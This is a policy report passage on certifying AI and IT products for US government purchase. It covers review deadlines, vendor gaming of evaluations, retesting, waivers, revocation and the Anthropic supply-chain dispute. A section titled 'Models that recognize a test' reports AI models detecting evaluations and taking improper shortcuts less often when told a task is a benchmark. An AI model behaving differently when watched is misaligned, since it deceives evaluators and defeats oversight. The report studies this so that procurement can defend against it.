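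Deadlines can also keep reviews moving, provided the authority faces a consequence for missing one. The CMVP can drop a module if its laboratory doesn't respond for 180 days. In 2024, atsec reported that the program had promised to answer laboratories within seven days during the comment stage. On 30 November 2026, 12 of the 19 modules awaiting the CMVP's response had been waiting longer than seven days, five of them since September. The promise may have lapsed by then, but either way a laboratory has no remedy if the CMVP doesn't answer.

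If the authority misses a review deadline, the product could be approved automatically. This protects vendors from an understaffed authority, but it would let products through without review when the authority is busiest. Vendors might also send confusing reports to use up the review time. Refusing by default is safer for buyers, but it lets the authority block a product by doing nothing.

For AI, the default could depend on the risk. A simple product that has passed its laboratory tests could get a 60-day provisional certificate if the office has not decided within 30 days. A riskier product would remain uncertified, and the head of the office would have to publish the reason for the delay and a new date. In both cases, the clock should stop while the office waits for an answer from the vendor or laboratory, and the office should publish the median and longest waits at each stage. If most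 of the delay is in the laboratories, the authority should accredit more of them before it shortens its own reviews.

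## Preventing and detecting gaming

A shorter review also gives the authority less time to notice that a vendor has misled it. Gaming means deliberately making a product look better under evaluation than it is in use. A vendor can do this by making a false statement, omitting an unfavorable fact, submitting a special version of the product, or running many tests and reporting only the best result. Lying about a contract requirement can lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution. A vendor that omits a fact or reports only its best result may not have broken any rule, unless the agency explicitly prohibited doing so.

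### False statements

The US government's main remedy is the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A contractor that bills an agency while hiding its failure to meet the contract's security requirements may have made such a claim. In October 2021, the Department of Justice started an initiative to bring these cases. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022), it reached the first settlement in February 2022. Several more have followed.

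| Contractor | Amount paid | Contract or product |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Gene sequencing systems |
| Guidehouse | $7.6 million | Rental assistance website |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Work for the Army and Air Force |
| Nan McKay and Associates | $3.7 million | Rental assistance website |
| Comprehensive Health Services | $930,000 | Medical services |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Sponsored research |
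| LOGZONE | $507,144 | Two Navy contracts |

The rental assistance case is the closest to a dispute over a product evaluation. Guidehouse and Nan McKay shared responsibility for ensuring that New York's pandemic rent relief application underwent security testing before launch. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the government alleged that they failed to do so.

Settlements usually leave the allegations untested in court, but MORSECORP admitted some of the facts, including that it had not ensured its outside email provider met FedRAMP's Moderate baseline (Alston & Bird lists the admissions). The government does not have to show that anyone broke in, a lesson Suarez and Mieczkowski (2025) draw from the Georgia Tech case in *Government Contractors Face Rising Risk*.

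Individuals can also face criminal charges. The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) reports that a federal grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that she misled agencies for more than a year about the security of a cloud platform and obstructed federal audits. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* adds that she allegedly claimed the platform met FedRAMP's High baseline, and that at least six agencies used it. An indictment is only an accusation, but if this one is accurate, even a program that requires an independent assessor can miss flaws that a manager conceals.

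The Act works best against a specific statement that prosecutors can prove false. If a vendor reported a 2 percent failure rate on phishing requests when its testers had measured 9 percent, the test records would prove the report false. A promise that a model is "truthful" is much harder for prosecutors to disprove. An agency that wants legal protection should therefore require the vendor to state the result, the number of requests and the exact configuration it tested.

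### What Microsoft left out of its security plan

A vendor can mislead an agency without making a plainly false statement. In 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. To address this requirement, Microsoft had US personnel with security clearances, called "digital escorts," supervise the foreign engineers. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far more advanced technical skills.

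ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department's IT agency in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that a screened operator escorts any unscreened staff who need access. The agency accepted the plan even though Microsoft did not mention China in it, or disclose that the unscreened staff included foreigners working abroad or that some escorts worked for a staffing company.

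Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escort arrangement and that the government had approved it. It did not directly answer ProPublica's questions about the plan. In a statement, it said escorted sessions were "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations," and that it had stopped using China-based engineers on the department's systems. The plan did describe escorts, but an official could have read the whole passage without learning that engineers were based in China, the fact most likely to change the decision.

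The outside assessor did not solve the problem. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the firm it paid for its assessments, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos told ProPublica that it determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately. It did not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan, or whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign. Kratos strongly denied a former Microsoft employee's claim that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted.

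Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft and an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. In September, the department banned vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor." A specific question makes it much riskier for a vendor to leave something out. If the department had asked Microsoft to list every country from which anyone could work on its systems, Microsoft would have had to name China or give a false answer. An agency buying an AI product could ask the vendor to list every difference between the product the evaluator tested and the one on sale.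 Such questions take little effort, but they reveal only what an official thinks to ask about.

### A special version for the test

In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 with a high score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Meta labeled the version as experimental, so a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) warns that nothing guarantees that a version on the Arena leaderboard matches the one customers can use.

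The tested and released versions can also differ for good reasons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with some outside filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of these requests. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused them from the start.

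OpenAI fixed a problem that an outside tester found, which is the opposite of gaming. But an agency that read only the first results would have misjudged the later variant. Someone should therefore test the product again after release.

### Picking the best of many tries

A vendor can improve its score without improving its product at all. Suppose it has ten variants of a model that are equally good, and their scores differ only because of chance. Some will be lucky. If the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations of test noise above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical score strays from the mean.)

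A model that helps with 4 percent of phishing requests should fail about 12 times in a test of 300 requests. The luckiest of ten such variants would fail only about 7 times, a reported rate of 2.4 percent. The effect is worse when the product should not pass. The table assumes a limit of 5 percent, or 15 failures in 300, and a true failure rate of 6 percent for every variant.

| Variants tested | Average lead of the best score over the mean, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one variant passes |
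|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28 percent |
| 2 | 0.56 | 48 percent |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80 percent |
| 10 | 1.54 | 96 percent |
| 27 | 2.00 | Over 99 percent |

A longer test reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 1,500 requests, one such variant would pass about one time in eighteen, but with ten variants, at least one would pass more than 40 percent of the time.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first quarter of 2025. Developers could see every variant's score without having to publish them all. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

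*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck mattered by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two such scores will publish the higher one.

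LMArena had a stronger objection to the study's simulation of the advantage, which assumed how much variants differ. That assumption determined the result. The paper also gives inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

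The margins of error allow a rough check. Cohere's identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points above the mean. LMArena's smaller figure is plausible because more votes mean less noise. By either estimate, the advantage from luck alone is modest, though it could move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

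LMArena also pointed out that private testing helps developers find models that really are better, and that any developer may use it. In Cohere's second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that may partly reflect quality. But the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply didn't address the main point, that developers could publish their best score and withhold the rest. LMArena then promised that if a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

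Developers can also rerun a test under different conditions. OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered whether it had rerun tests in this way. Nobody has shown that it did. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in one of its tests, so outsiders could not easily check.

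### Training on the test

If a model has seen the questions in training, its score partly reflects memory. Training on similar questions can have a comparable effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. The share of comparisons the model won on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data in the mixture to 49.9 percent with 70 percent Arena data, while other tasks improved little.

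LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The objection limits the claim about Chatbot Arena, but this setup makes the result more relevant to purchasing rules, because a cheap government test would probably also use fixed questions and an automatic grader.

Training a model on questions similar to those in the evaluation is harmless if it also makes the model better at the agency's work, which a test on the agency's own cases would show.

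### Models that recognize a test

Test results can also be misleading when neither the vendor nor the evaluator has done anything wrong. AI models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated and may then behave differently. Fortune (2025) reported in October that evaluators saw signs of this in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said that it still considered the model safe but that its test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic.

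Later figures are higher but come from a different method. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the system card has little information about how the model's choices changed. The size of that change matters more to a buyer, because a model could notice most tests and still behave the same way in all of them.

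*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured a change in behavior. Models were given a task that they could finish by taking an improper shortcut, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one artificial setting. If the result held more widely, an obvious test would miss about four in five of the shortcuts the model takes in ordinary use.

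Evaluators cannot determine how often a model recognizes a test just by counting how often it mentions being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo warned the newer model might notice fewer tests or might just mention them less often.

Developers acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

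Agencies can reduce the risk of gaming by building tests from real staff requests and running them through the same accounts and tools the staff use. They can also grade a sample of the product's replies in everyday use and compare the failure rate with that in the test. Both methods require removing personal details, and neither guarantees that a model will treat the test as real work.

### Keeping questions secret

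A held-out test stops vendors from training on the exact questions, but only until they see them. When a model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor receives every test question. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their models to Chatbot Arena this way can collect all the test questions their models receive. A contract can forbid a vendor to keep the test questions or train on them, but the agency would have trouble checking that the vendor complied.

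An evaluator can detect some leaks by writing 3,000 requests at once and splitting them at random into two halves. It uses the first half for certification and keeps the second secret until it tests a later version of the model. Because the split is random, the halves should be equally difficult. If the later version does much better on the first half than on the second, the vendor has probably trained on the first.

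At ten minutes per request and $100 an hour, writing 3,000 requests would cost $50,000, far more than running them. Drawing them from past users' questions would be cheaper. Secrecy also disadvantages honest vendors, who cannot challenge a badly written question they never see. The authority could publish each set after its last use. A held-out test still would not detect a vendor that trains its model on thousands of similar questions.

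### Retesting the product in service

An evaluator can catch a vendor that submits a special version for certification by testing the product without warning through an ordinary agency account. The evaluator compares the product's failure rate with that of the certified version, using enough requests to tell a real difference from chance. The GSA clause already gives the government the right to run its own assessments.

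The usual formula for the number of requests to send to each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so two versions with the same true rate will appear to differ one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will detect a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times in five. For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests for each version.

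| Rise in failure rate | Requests for each version |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 percent | 200 |
| 4 to 8 percent | 550 |
| 2 to 4 percent | 1,140 |
| 2 to 3 percent | 3,820 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 percent | 11,700 |

At the prices assumed earlier for computing and human checks, 1,140 requests cost about $600, so money is not the main obstacle for simple tests. Rare failures take more requests to detect. Detecting a doubling in the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.4 percent takes 11,700 requests, about ten times as many as a doubling from 2 to 4 percent. For an AI agent at $20 a run, that many runs would cost $234,000 per version.

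Frequent retests also produce false alarms. An unchanged product will look significantly worse about once in 40 tests. Over 12 monthly retests, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly a quarter. An authority could run a second test after a bad result before it accuses anyone, which would make false alarms very rare. But if each test catches a real doubling 80 percent of the time, both will catch it only 64 percent of the time.

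A retest works only if the vendor cannot tell which requests come from the evaluator. A dishonest vendor that recognized the evaluator's account could give it the certified version and everyone else a cheaper one. The evaluator can make its requests harder to recognize by spreading them over several weeks and many staff accounts.

### Reporting every run

Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. A purchasing scheme could similarly require the evaluator to register each test with the authority before sending the first request. The authority would then know how many attempts the vendor made before passing.

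Registration costs almost nothing to run, but it may discourage useful testing. A vendor that expects every failure to become public may not bring an early version to an accredited laboratory, where specialists could find faults while they are still easy to fix. The authority could keep the early results confidential and publish only the number of attempts.

The rule also cannot cover tests that the vendor runs on its own computers. A vendor could write 300 phishing requests like the evaluator's, try 50 variants in private and submit the best. If its private test resembles the official one closely enough, the vendor will have chosen partly for quality and partly for luck on its own requests, and the luck will not carry over to new ones. The authority should therefore require one new test, with previously unused requests, after the vendor has chosen its variant. A test with 1,500 requests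 would cost about $780 at the same prices and would catch most of the 6 percent variants that passed as the best of ten.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee may know about a false score or a hidden variant that no outside test would reveal. Under the False Claims Act, private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money it recovers, so the rewards need no separate budget. According to the Department of Justice, a whistleblower started the MORSECORP case and received 18.5 percent of the settlement, or $851,000. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2024) reports that another whistleblower started the case over New York's rental assistance website.

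But whistleblowing is slow. The MORSECORP settlement covered bills from January 2018 to February 2023. A developer that replaces its model every six months would have sold ten models in that time. And an employee who sees an omission that breaks no rule has no false claim to sue over. An AI purchasing scheme should let employees report such omissions directly to the authority and protect them from retaliation.

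Penalties discourage gaming only if they exceed what the vendor expects to gain. Suppose a vendor could save $1.55 million, GAO's average estimate for a FedRAMP authorization, by lying about its security, and has a one in five chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $7.75 million to make lying unprofitable. Of the seven payments in the table, only Illumina's was that large. The comparison is rough because the cases involve different requirements and losses, but it suggests that better detection is worth at least as much as larger fines, since doubling the chance of getting caught would halve the necessary penalty.

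Heavy penalties also have drawbacks. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* explains that LOGZONE's case depended on what the company knew. A vendor that fears liability may therefore prefer not to test for problems it would have to disclose, and small companies may decide not to bid. The Department of Justice partly offsets this by treating companies more leniently if they report their own violations, according to the National Law Review. An AI scheme could do the same for vendors that report a fault in a certified model before a retest reveals it.

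## Handling waivers, refusals and withdrawals

An agency may still want to buy a product that has failed its evaluation or never had one. If vendors expect the agency to buy anyway, they have little reason to pay for testing. The strength of an evaluation requirement therefore depends on how willing agencies are to go without products that don't meet it.

### The Orange Book mandate

The Orange Book expected vendors to start with a C2 rating and then build much more secure systems. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had earned one of the top three ratings, according to Lipner. He blames weak demand, including from the government. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, canceled the evaluation of its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted the system.

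The NSA's evaluation center had meanwhile shifted its focus to C2, with the slogan "C2 by '92." The 1987 policy requiring C2 systems was supposed to create demand. But the center finished only six evaluations across all levels in 1992, and its output did not peak until 1994, when it finished 17. Vendors and evaluators argued over what the standard meant, and evaluators insisted on design documents even for C2 products, whose written requirements were minimal.

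Some buyers installed products without waiting for certification. FCW's *DOD ignores security policy* (1998) reports that the Navy was installing Windows NT 4.0 on ships and ashore, although the only certified version was NT 3.5 on computers not connected to a network. Microsoft had submitted NT 4.0 to the NSA in October 1997. Captain Dan Galik, who managed the Navy's information security program, said that most commercial users had ignored the certified version and that the Navy needed a network. He argued that NT 4.0 had the same C2 features but the NSA had not yet evaluated them, and that firewalls and other defenses added protection.

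The NSA's approval of NT 4.0 in December 1999 partly supports him, but the approved configuration needed a late service pack and several other fixes, so it was not quite what the Navy had installed. *If you need C2 security, you'll have to stick with NT 4.0* (Menke, 2000) quotes the technical director of the laboratory that evaluated NT 4.0, who expected agencies with a firm C2 requirement to wait at least two years for the next version, Windows 2000.

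Slow testing also drove vendors away. Sun Microsystems stopped submitting products to the NSA because, it told FCW, each version was obsolete by the time it got a rating. Sun went to English laboratories instead, where testing took months.

Lipner's view that agencies could hardly avoid C2-rated systems is consistent with FCW's report if he is counting product lines rather than versions. An agency could easily buy an unrated version of a product whose older version had a rating.

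### Formal exceptions for national security systems

The rule that followed formally allowed exceptions. From July 2002, agencies could buy commercial security products for national security systems only if the products had passed an approved evaluation. CNSS, the interagency committee that sets the policy, concedes in *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) that evaluated products did not meet every need and that evaluations lagged behind technology. In GAO's 2006 survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the list of these products did not have the latest versions.

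The committee banned blanket and open-ended waivers but let agencies defer compliance under several conditions:

- The deferral covered one product for one use, normally for no more than a year.
- The agency's head or a delegate named in writing, usually the chief information officer, had to approve it.
- The agency had to explain why no evaluated product would do and provide evidence that its choice was adequate.
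- The vendor had to submit the product for evaluation as a condition of purchase.
- The agency had to send the paperwork to the NSA.

If the product later failed its evaluation, the committee recommended removing it. But the chief information officer could keep it by accepting the risk in writing and ordering follow-up work. An agency that had built a system around the product would have had a strong incentive to do so.

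Agencies could not defer the requirement for encryption products. The U.S. Air Force's undated flowchart *Approved Products List* also appears to mark waivers for cryptographic modules as "not allowed" by law. Exceptions were still needed, however, and FedRAMP now lets cloud providers run patched modules before they are validated.

### Cloud services without authorization

OMB told agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014. Five years later, GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* reported that 15 of the 24 largest agencies were using services FedRAMP had not authorized. One agency used 90 of these services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Only seven agencies said all their services were authorized.

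Officials gave GAO several reasons for using services without FedRAMP authorization. Two agencies could not find an authorized service that met their needs. Another said the process cost providers too much unless they had enough federal customers. A fourth had issued its own authorization while the provider was still going through FedRAMP. So some of these services had been through a security review, and the count does not show how many were unsafe.

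OMB did not collect data on unauthorized services, so agencies had little reason to fear consequences for using them. In its 2024 audit, GAO reported that nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, still used such services in late 2022. The drop from 15 may not be a real improvement, because GAO took the 15 from its own survey and the nine from what agencies had told OMB. GSA and OMB set up a process for monitoring compliance in September 2023 but had not fully implemented it by the audit.

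### Microsoft's government cloud

A buyer that follows the rules can also become dependent on a product before its review is finished. In 2026 ProPublica described how this happened with GCC High, a Microsoft package of email, chat and other services for agencies with sensitive data. Its account draws on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

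The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after its own review and one by an outside assessor, and soon deployed it. FedRAMP began its review that April. Its reviewers wanted diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, starting with the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details.

The reviewers never got diagrams they considered adequate. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the process and told Microsoft to start over. The Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, then sided with Microsoft at a meeting with FedRAMP. Her department could not easily stop using the product, and other agencies and defense contractors had adopted it too.

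A new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, reopened the review in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only two of the services and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture," but also noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High. On 26 December 2024, FedRAMP authorized GCC High with conditions for further oversight and, in a cover report, warned agencies of unknown risks.

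Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, had never received the team's criticism and had since met the conditions. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. He argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessors it approves. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

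Bergin had a point about the diagrams, since a vendor can't reliably meet an unwritten requirement. GSA's description of FedRAMP's role is also consistent with authorizing a product while warning buyers about it. But ProPublica reports that agencies often lack the staff to review products thoroughly themselves, and many will treat an authorization as approval whatever the cover report says.

The reviewers could not tell how secure GCC High was, though ProPublica did not report a break-in caused by the missing information. In 2020, FedRAMP could have withheld authorization with little harm to anyone but Microsoft. By 2024, refusing would have disrupted several agencies, so Microsoft risked much less by giving an incomplete answer.

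### Taking a certificate away

Authorities have milder options than revocation. The CMVP can move a module to its historical list, which lets agencies keep using it at their own risk. FedRAMP can impose a corrective action plan. It imposed one on Kratos, the firm that assessed GCC High, because it thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

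Removing a product can be difficult even when attackers are exploiting it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) examined two Ivanti products, one that lets staff connect to a network remotely and one that controls which users and devices can join a network. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US body for the Common Criteria, certified both after the government issued emergency directives about them.

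| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known flaws |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious flaws |
| 19 and 29 January | The government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the NSA issue emergency directives |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May | The inspector general's office alerts NIAP |
| 30 July 2025 | Both products are still on the certified list |
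| 23 September 2025 | NIAP has removed the 2024 versions but not newer ones certified in June |

The laboratory had retested the products with Ivanti's first patches, and NIAP relied on the laboratory's report. NIAP's officials said they did not know that Ivanti had disclosed another flaw and replaced those patches. The evaluation was also too narrow, because the laboratory tested one product only as a general network device, although Ivanti sold it mainly for secure remote connections.

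NSA officials said that NIAP had no policy for removing a product from its list because of new vulnerabilities, although its manual required the director to withdraw a certificate if a product clearly no longer qualified. NIAP has since adopted a removal policy and agreed to publish the reasons for each removal. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the list could have led agencies to install vulnerable products, but did not identify any agency that had.

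NIAP had a procedural excuse for not acting. But even with good procedures, an authority may hesitate to revoke a certificate, because revocation would disrupt existing customers and expose the authority's own mistake. The NSA had ordered its rating system for buyers such as the Navy, and FedRAMP had built its list for agencies such as the Justice Department. In both cases, the strongest pressure to accept a product came from within the government.

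Agencies can reduce that pressure by having a replacement ready. Suppose an AI assistant saves 5,000 employees one hour each per week. If an hour of their time is worth $60, the assistant saves $300,000 a week. If replacing it takes 16 weeks, the agency loses $4.8 million worth of work. If a second certified product can take over in two weeks, the agency loses $600,000, and the vendor will find a threat to withdraw the certificate much more believable.

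### Exceptions for AI products

Only a few companies make the strongest AI models, so an agency that needs one may have no good alternative. Agencies have also adopted models before settling the rules for them. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That was two years before NSPM-11.

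In that memorandum, the White House criticized earlier "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave national security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. An agency can more easily refuse one supplier's model when it has a second supplier, unless both suppliers' models fail the same test.

A purchasing rule will still need exceptions. Suppose a model fails the phishing test but an agency urgently wants it.

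| Exception | What the agency may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring waiver with a named official | Use the model for six months, with the agency head's signature and reasons | Repeated renewals can make it permanent |
| Conditional approval | Use the model while the vendor fixes its filters by a set date | Dependence grows before anyone checks the fix |
| Restricted use | Summarize public documents, with no access to email | Staff may start using it for other work |
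| Public waiver list | Use the model after publishing its name, the reason and the expiry date | The list may help attackers find weak systems |

A public list works best alongside one of the other exceptions. With such a list, GAO would not have had to survey agencies about unauthorized cloud services. The list would also show whether an agency keeps renewing the same waiver or many agencies need the same missing product. The agency could keep the technical details of a weakness confidential, and a classified program could report to an inspector general instead of publishing.

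Restricted use is the safest exception if software enforces the restriction, for example by blocking the model's connection to email. If the agency needs the risky function, an expiring waiver is better than conditional approval because the permission ends unless someone acts. A one-year waiver would outlast many models, so an AI waiver should cover one version and last no more than six months. The official should have to name a replacement for the model before signing the waiver.

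Conditional approval suits a minor fault with a clear fix, but the authority needs staff to check that the fix is made. FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees left when ProPublica asked about the conditions on GCC High's approval. The authority should also cap the number of users until the review is finished. A pilot with 200 employees would show whether a model is useful without making the whole agency dependent on it.

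### Exclusion without a failed test

A vendor can lose government business for reasons unrelated to its test results. GSA can suspend a model at any time, and NSPM-11 requires officials responsible for national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with its policies. Among other things, those policies prohibit AI that embeds ideological bias and aim to prevent vendors from disabling military AI systems.

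The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern or provide for an appeal, and it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. It is more detailed about exceptions. An agency that needs an excluded company may grant a waiver of up to a year, but the agency's head must personally report the waiver in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began before NSPM-11 and concerned the terms of a contract. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Anthropic declined to remove two restrictions on Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the president and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk. They also ordered all agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors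 from any business with it, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Hegseth acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The California court blocked one designation in March. In August it ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim."

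The other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend it while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed what they saw as limited financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

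The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A military that relies on a model has good reason to worry about what the vendor might do during an operation. Evaluating the current version cannot settle that concern, because the risk depends on the vendor's future conduct.

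Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the department could have just stopped buying Claude. He said Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

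The technology trade association CCIA shares some of these concerns. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018. Until then, both decisions can stand because they concern different statutes, though Anthropic argues that they conflict.

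### Keeping test results apart from policy disputes

An AI purchasing rule cannot prevent such disputes, but it can keep them from looking like failed evaluations.

| | Failed evaluation | Policy dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this version meet the published limit? | Will the vendor accept the government's terms? |
| Evidence | Saved requests, replies and grades | Contract terms, negotiations and predictions about conduct |
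| Vendor's remedy | Fix the product or appeal the result | Change its terms or go to court |
| Proportionate response | No certificate for that version | No contract on those terms |

The authority should publish its criteria in advance and give written reasons that identify the criterion a product failed. If an agency rejects a certified model because of its terms of use, the certificate should stay in force so that other agencies can still buy the model and the public record shows that it passed. A government-wide exclusion should require separate legal authority, notice to the vendor and a chance to respond. If the evidence is classified, the government could give the vendor an unclassified summary and show the rest to a judge.

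A simple retest on appeal gives bad products a second chance to pass. If vendors could discard a failed 1,500-request test and try again, a product with a true failure rate of 6 percent, above the 5 percent limit, would have about a one in nine chance of passing, up from one in eighteen. The authority should instead add 1,500 new requests and apply the limit to all 3,000. The bad product's overall chance of passing then stays near 6 percent, while a product with a true failure rate of 4 percent that failed its first test by bad luck would win more than nine in ten appeals.

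Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and have an independent grader regrade the saved replies. This would also protect the government, because a vendor whose model failed could not plausibly blame politics if the independent grader reached the same count.

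## Checking whether certification made products safer

An authority can run fair tests and hear appeals promptly without knowing whether the products agencies buy have become any safer. To find out, it would have to count the faults that vendors fixed before sale only because of the testing. It could also check whether certified products are later found to have fewer faults than comparable uncertified ones, and whether their vendors fix faults faster.

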